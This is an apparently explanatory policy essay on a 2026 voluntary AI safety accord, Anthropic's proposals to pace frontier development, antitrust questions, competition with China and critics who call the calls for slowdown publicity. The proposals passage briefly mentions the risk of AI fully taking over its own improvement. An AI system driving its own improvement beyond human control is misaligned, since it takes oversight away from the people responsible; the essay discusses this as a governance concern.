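Enforcement is weak too. Trump called the accord "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the accord mentions no penalties, seems to let companies choose their own evaluators and doesn't require them to publish the findings. The White House later added deadlines for hiring auditors, but these are also voluntary.

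The omission of speed probably has more to do with politics than with law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. But the narrow scope also kept the companies out of legal danger. Since 1940 the Supreme Court has held that government officials' encouragement doesn't make an illegal agreement legal unless a statute authorises it, so Trump's signature could not have protected a pact to slow down.

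Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Proposals for legislation in November

By November, Amodei, who had earlier asked rivals to coordinate, was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Three of the five overlap with the accord. The other two concern speed. A law is the safest way to get them because companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with each other.

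Amodei still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps towards the framework without waiting for Congress.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would be enough for most exchanges of safety findings. It would give less protection to an agreement to limit pace, because subscribers could still sue and a court could disagree with the regulators.

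### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just completed two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

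The suspicion fits some proposals better than others. Suppose audits and board committees cost $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $65 billion in August, but a quarter of the revenue of a newcomer that makes $200 million. Such a rule protects the leaders. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier helps followers instead. If a follower is six months of normal progress behind and the leaders drop to half speed, the follower catches up in a year.

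A limit that slowed every company equally would keep the leading developers ahead. A proposal's design therefore matters more than its motive, and a proposal that leaves smaller developers free to catch up deserves more trust. The leaders' interest in staying ahead is also a good reason not to let them write the limit by themselves.

### Developers outside an American agreement

No company from China signed the accord, and Berkowitz found no similar shift in attitude there. Sacks and other critics argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous rivals catch up.

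Amodei accepts part of this. He wants democratic countries to slow down by no more than their lead. Epoch AI put that lead at an average of seven months, before Kimi K3 came out. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would be gone after 14 months, and the Americans would have gained seven extra months. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more slowly but gain the same seven months.

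That is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. His plan therefore depends on either a longer lead, which he wants to protect with export controls on chips, or an agreement with China. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China is a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects joint testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is optimistic, because satellites can't count training runs the way they could count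 missile silos. The US and Chinese governments have made a small start with plans for a hotline to report AI incidents.

### Whether the calls are publicity

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) described existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. The timing gave critics some support, since the essay appeared days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction and while the company was preparing its share sale. On the day of the endorsements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the calls for a slowdown were either an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

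Sacks's test is reasonable, because a company gives up far more by delaying than by making a statement. OpenAI did fairly well by that test. It paused some training in the summer, then postponed its share sale, and later in September dropped a planned release. Anthropic let outsiders in to watch its work, which exposes it to embarrassment, but it did not postpone its own share sale. Karpf (2026) raised that objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and also doubted that evaluators could do the job of bank supervisors without a government's power to punish.

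A developer that refuses to slow down alone may be insincere about wanting a slowdown, or it may want a joint one but expect its rivals to keep racing. Outsiders can't tell which is true from its speed. They could learn more from how it responds when someone offers a binding limit that also covers its rivals, but by late 2026 the developers had not yet faced one.
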